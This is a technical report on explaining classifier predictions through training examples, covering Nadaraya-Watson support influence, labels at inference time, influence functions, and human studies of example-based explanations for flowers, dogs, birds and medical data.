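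The colours in the helpful row also depend on which photographs are in the training set, which has only 20 of each flower. If none of the barbeton daisies had the query's colour, the helpful images would differ from it in colour whatever features the network used. A user can check this by looking through the 20 photographs. If some barbeton daisies do have the query's colour but rank below the others, that is evidence against the explanation by colour.

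A direct test would be to shift the query's hue to match one of the helpful daisies, leave everything else in the photograph unchanged, and run the vote again. If the sunflowers had gained weight because of the query's colour, their total weight should drop and the weight of the matching daisies should rise. The test should also apply the same shift to some flowers that the classifier gets right, because an unnatural colour might itself disrupt the network's predictions, regardless of any similarity to sunflowers. Each recoloured photograph takes a single run of the network.

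Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, did something similar with the whole flower dataset. They trained a ResNet-18 and tested it on photographs whose hue they had rotated by up to 180 degrees in either direction. Its accuracy was 66.79 per cent on the original photographs and averaged 13.41 per cent over the shifts. This was the largest drop among the eight datasets they tried; on photographs of cats and dogs, accuracy fell from 69.87 to 37.56 per cent. When they varied the colours at random during training, the network scored 68.75 per cent on the original flowers and 68.44 per cent on the shifted ones.

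This makes the colour half of Wang and Sabuncu's explanation much more plausible. They also trained their networks without colour changes, varying the photographs only by flipping and cropping. But a network can depend heavily on colour in general and still misclassify a particular daisy because of its background. Lengyel and colleagues also measured ordinary predictions, not distances to support images. The experiment does suggest varying the colours in training as a remedy, and doing so did not reduce accuracy on flowers.

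The three queries are also too few to show how common such mistakes are. Wang and Sabuncu print more examples in their appendix, but these are selected too. With an error rate of 43 per cent on 6,149 test photographs, the classifier got about 2,600 flowers wrong, so anyone looking for a striking case will find one. One could measure the pattern by comparing colours automatically for every misclassified flower and counting how often the most harmful image is closer in colour to the query than the most helpful one is. That count would need a baseline, such as the same count for randomly chosen images from the two classes.

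### Acting on the lists

Wang and Sabuncu suggest that, after looking at the support images, a user might correct the prediction by hand or remove the confusing images from the support set. They also suggest automatically flagging predictions by confidence to find queries worth looking at. They present these ideas as possibilities, not as procedures they had tested.

Correcting a prediction by hand is the safer option because it affects nothing else. But it requires a user who can recognise a barbeton daisy and a way to choose which predictions to check. Confidence is a doubtful basis for that choice with flowers, since the NW head's calibration error on them was 19.1 per cent.

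Removing support images changes the vote for every later query. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "sunflower" has 0.50 of the vote for the daisy, spread evenly over 20 photographs at 0.025 each, and "barbeton daisy" has 0.30. The user has to remove nine sunflower photographs before the correct class leads, by 0.30 to 0.275. Suppose the same 20 photographs also supply 0.60 of the vote, again spread evenly, for a real sunflower that the classifier had been getting right. Removing nine leaves 0.33 out of a remaining 0.73, so the probability of "sunflower" falls from 0.60 to 0.45. The daisy's list of support images doesn't show this side effect, so a user should rerun the vote on other labelled images before deleting anything.

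The removal also leaves the feature extractor unchanged. If the network does group flowers by colour, it will still do so, and the next yellow daisy may end up near yellow flowers of a third kind.

### Support sets from a single hospital

In their follow-up, Wang and colleagues change the extractor instead, by manipulating the support set during training. They are concerned with classifiers that perform well on images from the hospitals that supplied the training data but badly on images from a new hospital. Hospitals differ in how they stain tissue and in how common a disease is among their patients. Suppose one hospital stains its slides darker and contributes more slides with tumours. If the support set is drawn from all hospitals, a dark query is closer to other dark slides, most of which show tumours, so the extractor can lower the loss by encoding the stain.

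Wang and colleagues remove this incentive by drawing each support set from one hospital, with equal numbers of images from each class. Every slide in the set then has roughly the same stain, so the stain no longer helps identify the slides with the query's label. The queries come from all the hospitals, so the extractor also has to find features that work when the query and the support images come from different hospitals. A second variant adds a penalty whenever two hospitals' support sets lead to different predictions for the same query. It did about as well as the simpler version but takes more computation and has an extra setting to tune.

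They tested the method on two tasks, detecting tumours in lymph node tissue and detecting melanoma in skin lesions. For both, they trained on images from three hospitals, used those from a fourth to choose among models and tested on those from a fifth. Their networks started from pretrained weights, unlike those in the first paper. They report F1 for the skin lesions because melanomas are rare. F1 combines the share of flagged lesions that are melanomas with the share of melanomas that the classifier flags. The NW results below are for full mode, and the ± values are standard deviations between training runs.

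| Method | Tissue, accuracy | Skin lesions, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 58.2 ± 2.9 |
| NW head, hospitals mixed | 72.0 ± 6.7 | 61.9 ± 3.5 |
| NW head, one hospital per support set | 80.0 ± 2.7 | 69.6 ± 2.3 |
| CLOvE | 79.9 ± 3.9 | 66.2 ± 2.2 |

CLOvE, the strongest competing method, trains a classifier to be well calibrated at every hospital. It matches the single-hospital NW head on tissue, but the NW head scores higher on lesions, reaching 71.1 in cluster mode. The mixed NW head's smaller gain on lesions probably comes from balancing the classes, since ordinary training with balanced classes scored 63.0.

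On new tissue images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, the method was less accurate with single-hospital support sets (92.8 per cent) than with mixed ones (96.1 per cent). Training an NW head on tissue also took 14 hours instead of 7. The method needs several examples of every class from every source, but in a third dataset, satellite images from five regions of the world, some classes were scarce in some regions. In the worst region, the single-region NW head reached 35.0 per cent in full mode and 37.8 per cent when it averaged separate votes for each region, compared with 40.1 per cent for CLOvE.

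These experiments also compare changing the vote after training with changing it during training. Wang and colleagues took the networks trained on mixed support sets, held a separate vote for each hospital and averaged the three predictions. Tissue accuracy stayed at 71.9 per cent, and the lesion score rose two points to 63.9. Drawing the support sets from single hospitals during training raised both by about eight points. This suggests that rearranging the vote has only a limited ability to correct a misleading feature once the extractor has learned it, although deleting well-chosen harmful images might do more than averaging separate votes.

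In the appendix, Wang and colleagues found the 20 nearest training images for every tissue image from the test hospital and recorded which hospital each neighbour came from. Some hospitals supplied many more neighbours than others when training used mixed support sets, but the three shares were more even with single-hospital support sets. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the features depend less on the hospital. Since the count covers the whole test set, it is much better evidence than a few chosen pictures. However, it averages over queries, and the shares could also be even if each query drew all its neighbours from one hospital and different queries drew on different ones. Wang and colleagues print the eight nearest neighbours of three queries, and each query's neighbours do come from a variety of hospitals. Counting the hospitals separately for each query would show whether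 that holds across the test set.

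## When the query's true label is unknown

Wang and Sabuncu state that support influence requires the query's true label and so can't be computed while the classifier is in use. People usually run a classifier on a photograph because they don't know what it shows, so the score is unavailable when they most want to know whether to trust the prediction. Counting which hospitals an image's neighbours came from, by contrast, doesn't require a diagnosis.

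### What depends on the label

The query's true label is used only in the formula, where it determines which class's probability counts as $f$ and which support images match the query, and therefore determines the sign of every score. The features, distances and weights don't depend on it.

A better feature extractor or a larger support set wouldn't solve this, because a score that separates harmful images from helpful ones has to use some information about the query's true label. Without that label, a user can only substitute a guess or give up separating the two.

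### Using the predicted label

The obvious guess is the label that the classifier predicts. In the five-image example, that is "walker hound" instead of "beagle". Putting it into the formula changes most of the scores:

| Support image | Label | Weight | Score with the true label (beagle) | Score with the predicted label (walker hound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | beagle | 0.30 | 1.030 | −0.357 |
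| B | beagle | 0.10 | 0.182 | −0.105 |
| C | walker hound | 0.35 | −0.431 | 0.773 |
| D | walker hound | 0.15 | −0.163 | 0.194 |
| E | redbone | 0.10 | −0.105 | −0.105 |

C and D, which caused the error, now count as helpful, and the two beagles count as harmful. Deleting A, which this list ranks as most harmful, would raise the probability of "walker hound" from 0.50 to 0.714 and make the mistake worse.

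E's score stays the same because "redbone" is wrong under either label. Whenever a prediction is wrong, the substitution changes the scores only for images of the predicted class and the true class. With 200 bird species, images of the other 198 would keep exactly the same scores. This helps little, because the most helpful images always belong to the true class, and the most harmful ones often belong to the predicted class.

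Scores computed with the predicted label are identical to support influence when the prediction is right. Wang and Sabuncu's ResNet-18 classified 53 per cent of the test birds correctly in full mode, so these scores would have been exact for those photographs and badly wrong for the other 47 per cent. If the classifier is well calibrated, its confidence is the probability that the predicted-label scores are the true ones, which is 0.50 for the beagle query.

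The predicted-label scores do show which images the prediction depends on. C's score of 0.773 means that removing C would cut the probability of "walker hound" from 0.50 to 0.231, so it would be sensible to check C's label before relying on the prediction. "Helpful" and "harmful" are the wrong words for these scores. "Supporting" and "opposing" are better because they imply nothing about whether the prediction is correct.

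### A score for every candidate label

A user can also avoid guessing by computing the scores for every label that the query might have:

| Support image | If the query is a beagle | If it is a walker hound | If it is a redbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (beagle) | 1.030 | −0.357 | −0.357 |
| B (beagle) | 0.182 | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| C (walker hound) | −0.431 | 0.773 | −0.431 |
| D (walker hound) | −0.163 | 0.194 | −0.163 |
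| E (redbone) | −0.105 | −0.105 | infinite |

If the query belongs to one of the three breeds, one of these columns holds the true scores. Each row contains only two different numbers, because an image has the same score, $\ln(1-w)$, under every label except its own. For 200 species, a program would need to store two numbers per support image instead of 200.

An image is helpful only if the query belongs to its class. By the model's probabilities, A therefore has a 40 per cent chance of being helpful, C 50 per cent and E 10 per cent. When a classifier spreads its probability over many similar classes and gives each less than half, every support image is more likely to be harmful than helpful.

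The table is most useful to someone with partial knowledge, such as a user who can see that the dog isn't a walker hound but can't name its breed. C then scores −0.431 and D scores −0.163, whatever the breed is. The user only needs to know that the prediction is wrong to get exact scores for all images of the predicted class. People can often tell that much before they can give the right answer, and these images are the ones that produced the error. The helpful images remain unknown until somebody names the breed, unless the task has only two classes, in which case ruling out one label establishes the other.

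### Averaging over the labels

A long table is awkward to rank, so a user may prefer one number per image. One way to get it is to average each row, weighting each label's entry by the probability the model assigns to that label. The derivation that follows is this report's own and does not come from Wang and Sabuncu's paper.

Let $f_c$ be the probability of class $c$ before the removal and $f_c^{\text{new}}$ its probability afterwards. The image's score under label $c$ is $\ln(f_c/f_c^{\text{new}})$, so the average is

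$$\sum_c f_c \ln \frac{f_c}{f_c^{\text{new}}}$$

This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predictions, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. For A, it is 0.40 × 1.030 + 0.50 × (−0.357) + 0.10 × (−0.357) = 0.198. It is 0.171 for C, 0.016 for D and 0.010 for B.

The average can't be negative. If the query's true label were drawn from the model's predicted probabilities, no other prediction would have a lower average cross-entropy loss than the model's own. Removing an image can therefore only raise the average loss or leave it unchanged. This applies to both A and C. The average thus measures how much the prediction depends on an image, but it can't show that an image is harmful.

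The average also behaves differently from support influence when the weights are small. For an image with weight $w$ in a class with total probability $p$, it simplifies to

$$\ln(1-w) - p\ln\left(1-\frac{w}{p}\right) \approx \frac{w^2(1-p)}{2p}$$

Halving a small weight halves the image's support influence under each label but cuts its average across labels to a quarter, because the positive and negative scores nearly cancel. With $p = 0.40$ and a weight of 0.01, the average would be about 0.00008, less than a hundredth of the image's score under any single label. In full mode, where thousands of images share the vote, most averages would be close to zero.

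The average also does not rank images by weight across classes, because the factor $(1-p)/p$ is larger for images from improbable classes. If two redbone photographs with weights of 0.05 each replaced E, each would get an average of 0.018, more than D's 0.016, although D has three times the weight. E itself gets an infinite average because it is the only redbone.

Averaging with the probabilities after the removal would avoid the infinite value, but then no score could be positive. A would get −0.159, C −0.153 and E −0.105. The sign of an average depends on which probabilities the user averages with, so it doesn't show whether the image helps.

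### Where true labels come from

Support influence is a tool for queries whose true labels are known. The simplest source of such queries is a validation set, a collection of labelled images that the developers kept out of training. Wang and Sabuncu's examples are labelled test photographs of this kind. Developers can use a validation set to study errors before anyone relies on the classifier, but if the images come from the same sources as the training data, the set won't contain errors that occur only at a new hospital.

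In use, the true label sometimes arrives after the prediction. A laboratory may examine a skin lesion weeks after a classifier has assessed the photograph, and an audit can then review the wrong predictions. Users also report errors, but only those they notice, so their reports tend to miss plausible mistakes. Users often report only that a prediction is wrong, which is still enough to score the images of the predicted class.

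The label has to be correct, whatever its source. If the person who labelled the beagle query had written "walker hound", the scores would match the misleading ones in the predicted-label column. A user should check the query's label before concluding that a support image harmed the prediction.

Wang and Sabuncu's workflow, which uses cluster mode for everyday predictions and full mode for problem cases, fits well with labels that arrive late. A user can inspect the weights of a low-confidence prediction in full mode straight away, but can't compute support influence until the label arrives. Meanwhile, somebody should keep the features of the query and the support set. Both must come from the version of the extractor that made the prediction. After retraining, the same photograph will have different neighbours, so the new scores would explain a different prediction.

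### Showing the neighbours and their weights

The simplest explanation that needs no label is a list of support images in order of weight. Wang and Sabuncu print such lists together with the three most probable classes. For the beagle query, the order would be C, A and D, followed by B and E with equal weights. The top three are a walker hound, a beagle and another walker hound, so the user would know which two breeds to compare. In full mode, though, the classifier may have dozens of images of each breed, and the first five could all be walker hounds even if "beagle" has 40 per cent of the vote.

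Miftachov and colleagues print the same kind of list for a medical table. Their model, KernelICL, is a version of TabICL with an NW final layer. TabICL takes a whole training table and a new row as input. KernelICL wrongly predicts diabetes for a 67-year-old patient with a glucose reading of 194. The three neighbours on the list all have diabetes, with glucose readings of 190, 197 and 195 and ages of 66, 39 and 55. Miftachov and colleagues suggest that a practitioner would notice that the neighbours are much younger than the patient and might override the prediction. But the closest match is only a year younger, so a doctor could just as easily take the list as confirmation of the wrong diagnosis. When they chose the example, Miftachov and colleagues knew that the patient didn't have diabetes, and that knowledge makes the age difference look more significant than it would in a clinic.

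Their measurements are more convincing than the example. Across 55 datasets with two classes each, KernelICL with distance-based weights was right 82.87 per cent of the time, compared with 82.91 per cent for a version with the same training and an ordinary final layer, so the vote barely reduced accuracy. Limiting the vote to five equally weighted neighbours, few enough for a person to read, reduced accuracy to 81.28 per cent. This was 1.5 percentage points lower than when the researchers chose the number of neighbours for each dataset to maximise accuracy.

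They also compared five-neighbour votes for 154 patients in the diabetes dataset. Votes based on the model's features were right for 75.3 per cent of patients, and votes based on the table's raw columns were right for 68.8 per cent, or ten fewer patients. The feature-based neighbours resembled the patient more closely in glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors, than the raw-column neighbours did, but less closely in insulin and skin thickness. This is some evidence that the lists contain medically relevant matches, but it comes from a single dataset, and the researchers did not test whether doctors made better decisions with the lists.

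When applied to KernelICL, the support influence formula gives the exact effect of removing a patient from the final vote, but not of removing that patient from the training table. TabICL computes each patient's features from the whole table, including the labels, so deleting a row would change every other patient's features, which the formula assumes stay fixed.

### Evidence for each class

*SIC* raises two objections to explanations based on NW weights. First, the weights sum to 1 for every input, so some support images always appear similar to the query, even when someone has manipulated it to fool the classifier. Second, a list of whole images doesn't show which parts of them matter.

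*SIC* proposes a classifier that measures how similar the query is to a few real training images from each class, three in the main experiments. For each class, it divides the similarities by a temperature and adds them up, together with a fixed constant. The results don't have to sum to 1 across the classes, so a photograph of a teapot could score low for every breed of dog. The paper doesn't test this, because its experiments use only images from the classes in question. Because each class has its own sum, the user can look at the evidence for any class without knowing which is right.

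The classifier addresses the second objection by using a B-cos network as its feature extractor. For any image, the output of such a network equals a weighted sum of the pixel values. The program can therefore divide a class's score among the pixels and display the regions that contributed most, in both the query and the support images. In one support image for "TV/monitor", the keyboard in front of the screen contributed heavily, which a user would probably not have guessed from the photograph and its label. For the daisy that Wang and Sabuncu's classifier took for a sunflower, such a map might show whether the petals or the leaves made the classifier treat the two flowers as similar. It would be less useful for telling whether the petals' colour or their shape mattered, because both occupy the same pixels.

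One of the misclassifications reported in *SIC* resembles the report's five-image example. The classifier labeled a photograph of two beagles as an American foxhound. Of the three support images for "beagle", the one with two dogs was highly similar to the query, and the two with a single dog were much less so. *SIC* concludes that the features encode the number of dogs. This hypothesis is useful to an engineer because the number of dogs is irrelevant to their breed. Three support images are too few to establish it, since they also differ in other ways. An engineer could test it by cropping the query to show only one beagle and checking whether the similarities change.

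The extra detail has a cost in accuracy. The supplement to *SIC* reports these results, with a ResNet-50 as the feature extractor for dogs and a DenseNet-121 for chest X-rays:

| Classifier | Dogs, 120 breeds | Chest X-rays, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.16% | 79.78% |
| NW head | 85.16% | 79.30% |
| SIC | 83.46% | 79.13% |

The dog networks started from pretrained weights, unlike those in Wang and Sabuncu's experiments, where the NW head reached 61.9 per cent on the same breeds. These results therefore give a better idea of how an NW head performs with a stronger extractor. The NW head was two points behind the ordinary network on dogs and half a point behind on X-rays. It may not be identical to Wang and Sabuncu's head, because *SIC*'s formula squares the distances and theirs doesn't.

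*SIC* evaluates its explanations with automated tests, mostly on computer-generated birds whose beaks, wings and other parts the researchers can remove or swap. Removing a part that the explanation marks as important should lower the class's probability. These tests check whether an explanation matches the network's behaviour, but not whether it helps people make better decisions.

### Do examples help people notice errors?

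Human studies give more direct evidence. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built two classifiers that match parts of the query with parts of example images before predicting. In a large study with everyday objects and birds, users found these matches more useful than plain nearest neighbours, and rejected wrong predictions more accurately with them than with any other explanation tested. People working with the classifier could also do better than either alone.

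Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, observe that most earlier experiments showed users examples only from the class that the classifier predicted. When species look similar, such examples tend to resemble the query even if the prediction is wrong. *PCNN* reports that users in the 2022 study accepted 81.5 per cent of the wrong bird predictions when they saw only examples from the predicted class. It proposes showing the nearest training image from each of the most probable classes instead.

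In the five-dog example, with three classes, this display would show C, A and E, the closest image of each breed. Each would have the highest score if its breed were the true label, so the display contains the top image from each column of the table of candidate labels. Showing only examples from the predicted class amounts to showing the "helpful" images from the predicted-label scores. The study's comparison of the two displays is therefore also evidence about which substitute for the true label serves users better.

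Nguyen and colleagues recruited 60 people without special knowledge of birds. Each person saw 30 photographs, each with its predicted species and five training images, and decided whether the prediction was right. For 33 participants, all five images came from the predicted species, while the other 27 saw one image from each of the five most probable species. The researchers drew from a pool of 300 correctly classified and 300 misclassified photographs, so random answers would have been right about half the time.

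| Result | Five images of the predicted species | One image from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| Wrong predictions that users rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Correct predictions that users accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |

With images from the predicted species alone, participants did little better than chance because they accepted almost every prediction. Images from several species more than doubled the share of errors they caught, but participants also rejected about twice as many correct predictions (20 per cent compared with 9). Seeing several species therefore made people better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but also more doubtful in general. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that too much doubt could harm urgent decisions.

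The experiment used equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions, which also favours the more doubtful group. On the test birds, the classifier was right 88.59 per cent of the time. If participants behaved the same way with that mix, their overall accuracy would be about 83 per cent with images from the predicted species and 76 per cent with images from five species. Both are lower than the accuracy they would get by accepting every prediction. The five-species display would give higher overall accuracy only if the classifier were right less than about 71 per cent of the time.

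Overall accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which may not be appropriate. Out of 1,000 ordinary predictions, the five-species display would lead users to catch about 31 more errors and reject about 99 more correct predictions. It would be worth using if missing an error is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct prediction. That could be true for melanomas, but probably not for an app that identifies garden birds. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way whatever the share of errors, but people who know that a classifier is usually right would probably accept more of its predictions.

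These results are only indirect evidence about the NW head. Nguyen and colleagues took the neighbours from a network with an ordinary head and showed users no weights. None of their participants saw supporting and opposing images in two labelled rows. The opposing row would probably include images of other species, as their successful display did, but the word "opposing" might lead users to discount those images.

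### Supporting and opposing examples

*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that includes a two-row display of this kind. The method works with two classes and an ordinary network, and it estimates each training image's effect through the network's parameters. It then sorts the images by whether they support or oppose the prediction and by whether they have the predicted label. If the classifier predicts "dog", the four groups are dogs that support the prediction, fish that support it, fish that oppose it and dogs that oppose it. To fill each group, the method keeps the images with the strongest influence, then chooses a few that resemble the query without all resembling one another.

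Nematov and colleagues define influence through the loss on the query's actual class, but they describe the groups of training images as supporting or opposing the prediction. When the prediction is wrong, influence on the actual class and influence on the predicted class have opposite signs. In their example of a fish misclassified as a dog, the supporting images are dogs, so the groups evidently refer to the predicted class.

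They also prove how the two versions are related. If the network gives "dog" a probability $p$, then any training image's scores for the two possible labels satisfy

$$I_{\text{fish}} = -\frac{p}{1-p}\, I_{\text{dog}}$$

With $p = 0.90$, an image that scores 0.01 if the query is a dog scores −0.09 if it is a fish. Changing the label multiplies every score by the same negative factor, which reverses the ranking. In a two-class task, a user can therefore find the most influential images without the true label and needs the label only to tell which end of the ranking is helpful. The averaged score is useless for this kind of influence because 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × (−0.09) is zero, and the same cancellation happens for every training image. Support influence follows the same scaling rule approximately when the weights are small.

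The user says whether the prediction looks correct, wrong or ambiguous, and the method uses this answer to select which groups of training images to show. For a correct prediction, it shows the two supporting groups. For an ambiguous one, it shows supporting images with the predicted label and opposing images with the other label, so that the user can compare both readings. For a wrong prediction, it shows all four groups. Because there are only two classes, a user who marks the prediction as correct or wrong has supplied the true label, so the method works without that label only in the ambiguous case.

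The network wrongly predicted "dog" for the query, which showed a fish with a person. People also appeared in all the dog photographs that supported the prediction and all the fish photographs that opposed it, but they were not a distinguishing feature of the fish photographs that supported it. Nematov and colleagues inferred from this pattern that the network associated people with dogs, and then found other misclassified fish photographs with people in them. They don't report how often the network classified such photographs correctly, so the strength of the association remains unclear.

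They tested the method more systematically on text messages by planting rules in the labels. For one rule, they added 110 French messages to the training set and labelled 88 as spam and 22 as legitimate. When the method explained a French message that the network called spam, the supporting examples should have been mostly French spam, and 99 per cent were. The opposing examples should have been mostly French messages labelled legitimate, and 90 per cent were. Ranking by influence alone did nearly as well, with 93 and 91 per cent. The difference was much larger for a rule about short messages with a question mark, where 88 per cent of the method's supporting examples fitted the rule, compared with 52 per cent for influence alone. Choosing examples that resemble the query thus seems to help with some patterns and make little difference with others.

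Nematov and colleagues asked 33 volunteers, from master's students to professors, to rate the explanations. All agreed that the contrast between the groups helped them understand the predictions. Of those with more knowledge of machine learning, 88 per cent said that the explanation of the wrong prediction helped, compared with 67 per cent of the rest. This is weaker evidence than the bird study because the volunteers gave opinions instead of making decisions that could be right or wrong, and none of them saw a different kind of explanation. Nematov and colleagues left out a comparison because they feared that participants would guess which method the researchers preferred. Showing each participant only one method, chosen at random, would have reduced that risk.

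In an NW vote, a support image can only support its own class, so two of the four groups, fish that support "dog" and dogs that oppose it, would always be empty. Images can fall into these two groups only when influence passes through the parameters.

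## Dogs and fish: influence that passes through the model's parameters

Support influence takes its name from the influence function that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. That function estimates how the loss on a query would change if the model had been trained without a particular image. A training image can affect this loss only through the model's parameters, which is how some photographs of dogs helped a network recognise a fish.

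### How far one image moves the parameters

Training searches for the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss over the $n$ training images. Koh and Liang let one image, $z$, count for slightly more than the others and work out where the lowest point moves. With a small extra share $\varepsilon$ for $z$, training would minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

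The derivation uses the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient of a loss, $\nabla L$, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian, $H$, is a square table of the second derivatives of the average training loss. Each entry is the rate at which one slope changes as one parameter increases, so the table describes how sharply the loss curves.

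At the end of training, the parameters sit at the bottom of the bowl, where every slope of the average loss is zero. The extra share for $z$ adds a slope of $\varepsilon\nabla L(z)$. The parameters therefore shift by some amount $\Delta$ until the curvature of the bowl cancels it. A shift of $\Delta$ changes the slopes by about $H\Delta$, so the new lowest point satisfies

$$H\Delta + \varepsilon\nabla L(z) \approx 0, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

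The inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, converts a slope into the distance the parameters move. The same slope moves them only a little where the bowl curves sharply, because the other training images hold them in place, and a long way where the bowl is nearly flat.

The loss on the query $q$ then changes by the query's own gradient multiplied by the shift. Removing $z$ is the same as setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/n$. The two minus signs cancel, and the estimated effect of removal is

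$$I_{\text{param}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

A positive value marks a helpful image, as with support influence. Wang and Sabuncu's summary of the method omits the minus sign in $-1/n$.

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, which it predicts for every input. Its loss is half the squared error, and its training values are 1, 2, 3 and 10. The best $\theta$ is their mean, 4. For the value 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1, so removing the 10 should shift $\theta$ by −6/4 = −1.5. For a query whose true value is 1, the gradient is 3, so the formula gives an influence of 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5, and the 10 counts as harmful. Retraining without the 10 gives $\theta$ = 2, and the query's loss falls from 4.5 to 0.5, a change of −4. The estimate is slightly off because the formula assumes a small change to the training set, which fits removing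 one image from 50,000 much better than removing a quarter of the data.

### Assumptions and computation

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss, and that the loss has second derivatives and is strictly convex, so that the Hessian has an inverse. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, which is a fully connected head applied to the pixels or to fixed features, meets these conditions. A deep network that learns its own features generally doesn't meet them, and engineers usually stop training it before its parameters reach a minimum.

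Koh and Liang address this with damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian so that the approximated loss curves upwards in every direction. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* recommends combining damping with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that never curves downwards. Either change makes the formula computable, but the result then describes a bowl-shaped approximation of the loss around the network's current parameters rather than the real loss.

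The other obstacle is the Hessian's size. Koh and Liang's logistic regression for handwritten digits has 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian would have more than 100 trillion. Koh and Liang use Hessian-vector products, which give the result of multiplying the Hessian by a chosen list of numbers without writing out the whole Hessian. Each product measures how the gradient changes when the parameters move a short way in the direction given by that list. For a single training image, this takes about as much computation as the gradient.

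With these products, an algorithm can search for the list $s$ that satisfies $Hs = \nabla L(q)$, improving its guess in each round. This list equals $H^{-1}\nabla L(q)$, the part of the formula that takes the most computation. It is the same for every training image, so the program finds it once per query and then needs only one gradient and one multiplication per training image. Koh and Liang also tried a faster version that uses a single random training image in each round. On a training set of 55,000 digits, ten runs of 5,000 rounds gave accurate results without using every image. Even this version is slow for large networks because, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* notes, the search often takes thousands of rounds.

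### The same fish in two classifiers

Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The first was Inception v3, then one of the best image networks. They kept its pretrained feature extractor fixed and trained only the final layer, so the classifier was a logistic regression on Inception's features. It classified 591 of 600 test images correctly.

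The second classifier was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, working on raw pixels. It scores a query by summing over the training images, multiplying a learned weight for each image by a similarity that falls quickly as its pixel distance from the query grows. The training loss has a sharp corner where no second derivative exists, so Koh and Liang substituted a smooth approximation when they computed influence.

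Koh and Liang then chose one photograph of a fish that both classifiers got right and plotted each training image's influence against its pixel distance from the query. In the support vector machine, influence shrank with distance, to almost none for images far from the query. Nearby fish were mostly helpful and nearby dogs mostly harmful. They compare this classifier to a soft nearest-neighbour rule, which also fairly describes an NW head.

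For Inception, influence was much less related to pixel distance. Both fish and dogs could be helpful or harmful, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs, including some with features very different from the query's. The two classifiers also had different kinds of images as their top two most helpful. Koh and Liang write that Inception had learned the distinctive characteristics of clownfish, while the support vector machine matched images superficially.

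The plots show that two correct predictions can depend on the training set in different ways. The support vector machine's prediction depends on photographs that match the query pixel by pixel, so an engineer should expect errors on fish in unfamiliar positions or against unfamiliar backgrounds. Inception's prediction depends on where training placed the boundary between dogs and fish, and images of both classes, at any distance from the query, helped to place it. The remark about clownfish is less well supported, because it relies on two photographs for a single query. Other properties of those photographs could also explain their ranking, which is the same problem as with Wang and Sabuncu's remark about the colour of the daisy.

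Inception's feature extractor stayed fixed in this experiment, as the extractor does in support influence. Some dog photographs were therefore helpful only because of the learned final layer. With an NW head on the same features, every dog photograph would have been harmful. Neither score measures how the photographs affected the features, though some of them may have been used to train Inception, because it also learned its features from ImageNet.

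Influence through the final layer can be strong. For each of the 591 correctly classified test images, Koh and Liang made an invisible change to one training image, tailored to that test image, and retrained the layer. This reversed the prediction for 335 of the test images. Altering ten training images per test image reversed all but one.

Koh and Liang also tested influence on an error whose cause they knew, in a model that predicts whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The training data contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of those who had not, leaving four children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was hard to see from the learned parameters, because 14 of the 127 patient characteristics had a larger parameter than the indicator for being a child. When they computed influence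 on a randomly chosen misclassified child, the four training children stood out, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three who had returned were harmful and the fourth was helpful. A vote among similar patients might have found the same four, but Koh and Liang did not test this.

### How a redbone can help a beagle

The gradients of the final layer show how an image of one class can help a query of another. For any image, let $p$ be the network's probabilities and $e_y$ a list with 1 for the true label and 0 elsewhere. The difference $p - e_y$ is the error in each class's probability. The gradient for one class's parameters is the error for that class multiplied by the image's features, so for a query with features $h$ and a training image with features $h_s$,

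$$\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z) = \bigl[(p-e_y)\cdot(p_s-e_s)\bigr]\times\bigl[h\cdot h_s\bigr]$$

Here $p_s$ and $e_s$ belong to the training image. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) derives this product for logistic regression. The second bracket measures how similar the features are. In many networks features can't be negative, so the second bracket can't be negative and the first bracket determines the product's sign.

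This product is the influence formula without the inverse Hessian. It describes how a single small training step on the image would change the query's loss, and a positive value means the step would lower it.

Take a beagle to which the network gives the probabilities 0.40 for beagle, 0.50 for walker hound and 0.10 for redbone. Its errors are (−0.60, 0.50, 0.10). The following training images have invented probabilities:

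| Training image | Beagle | Walker hound | Redbone | First bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle, partly confused with walker hounds | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.420 |
| Beagle, classified with near certainty | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| Walker hound | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.295 |
| Redbone, confused with walker hounds | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| Redbone, confused with beagles | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.225 |

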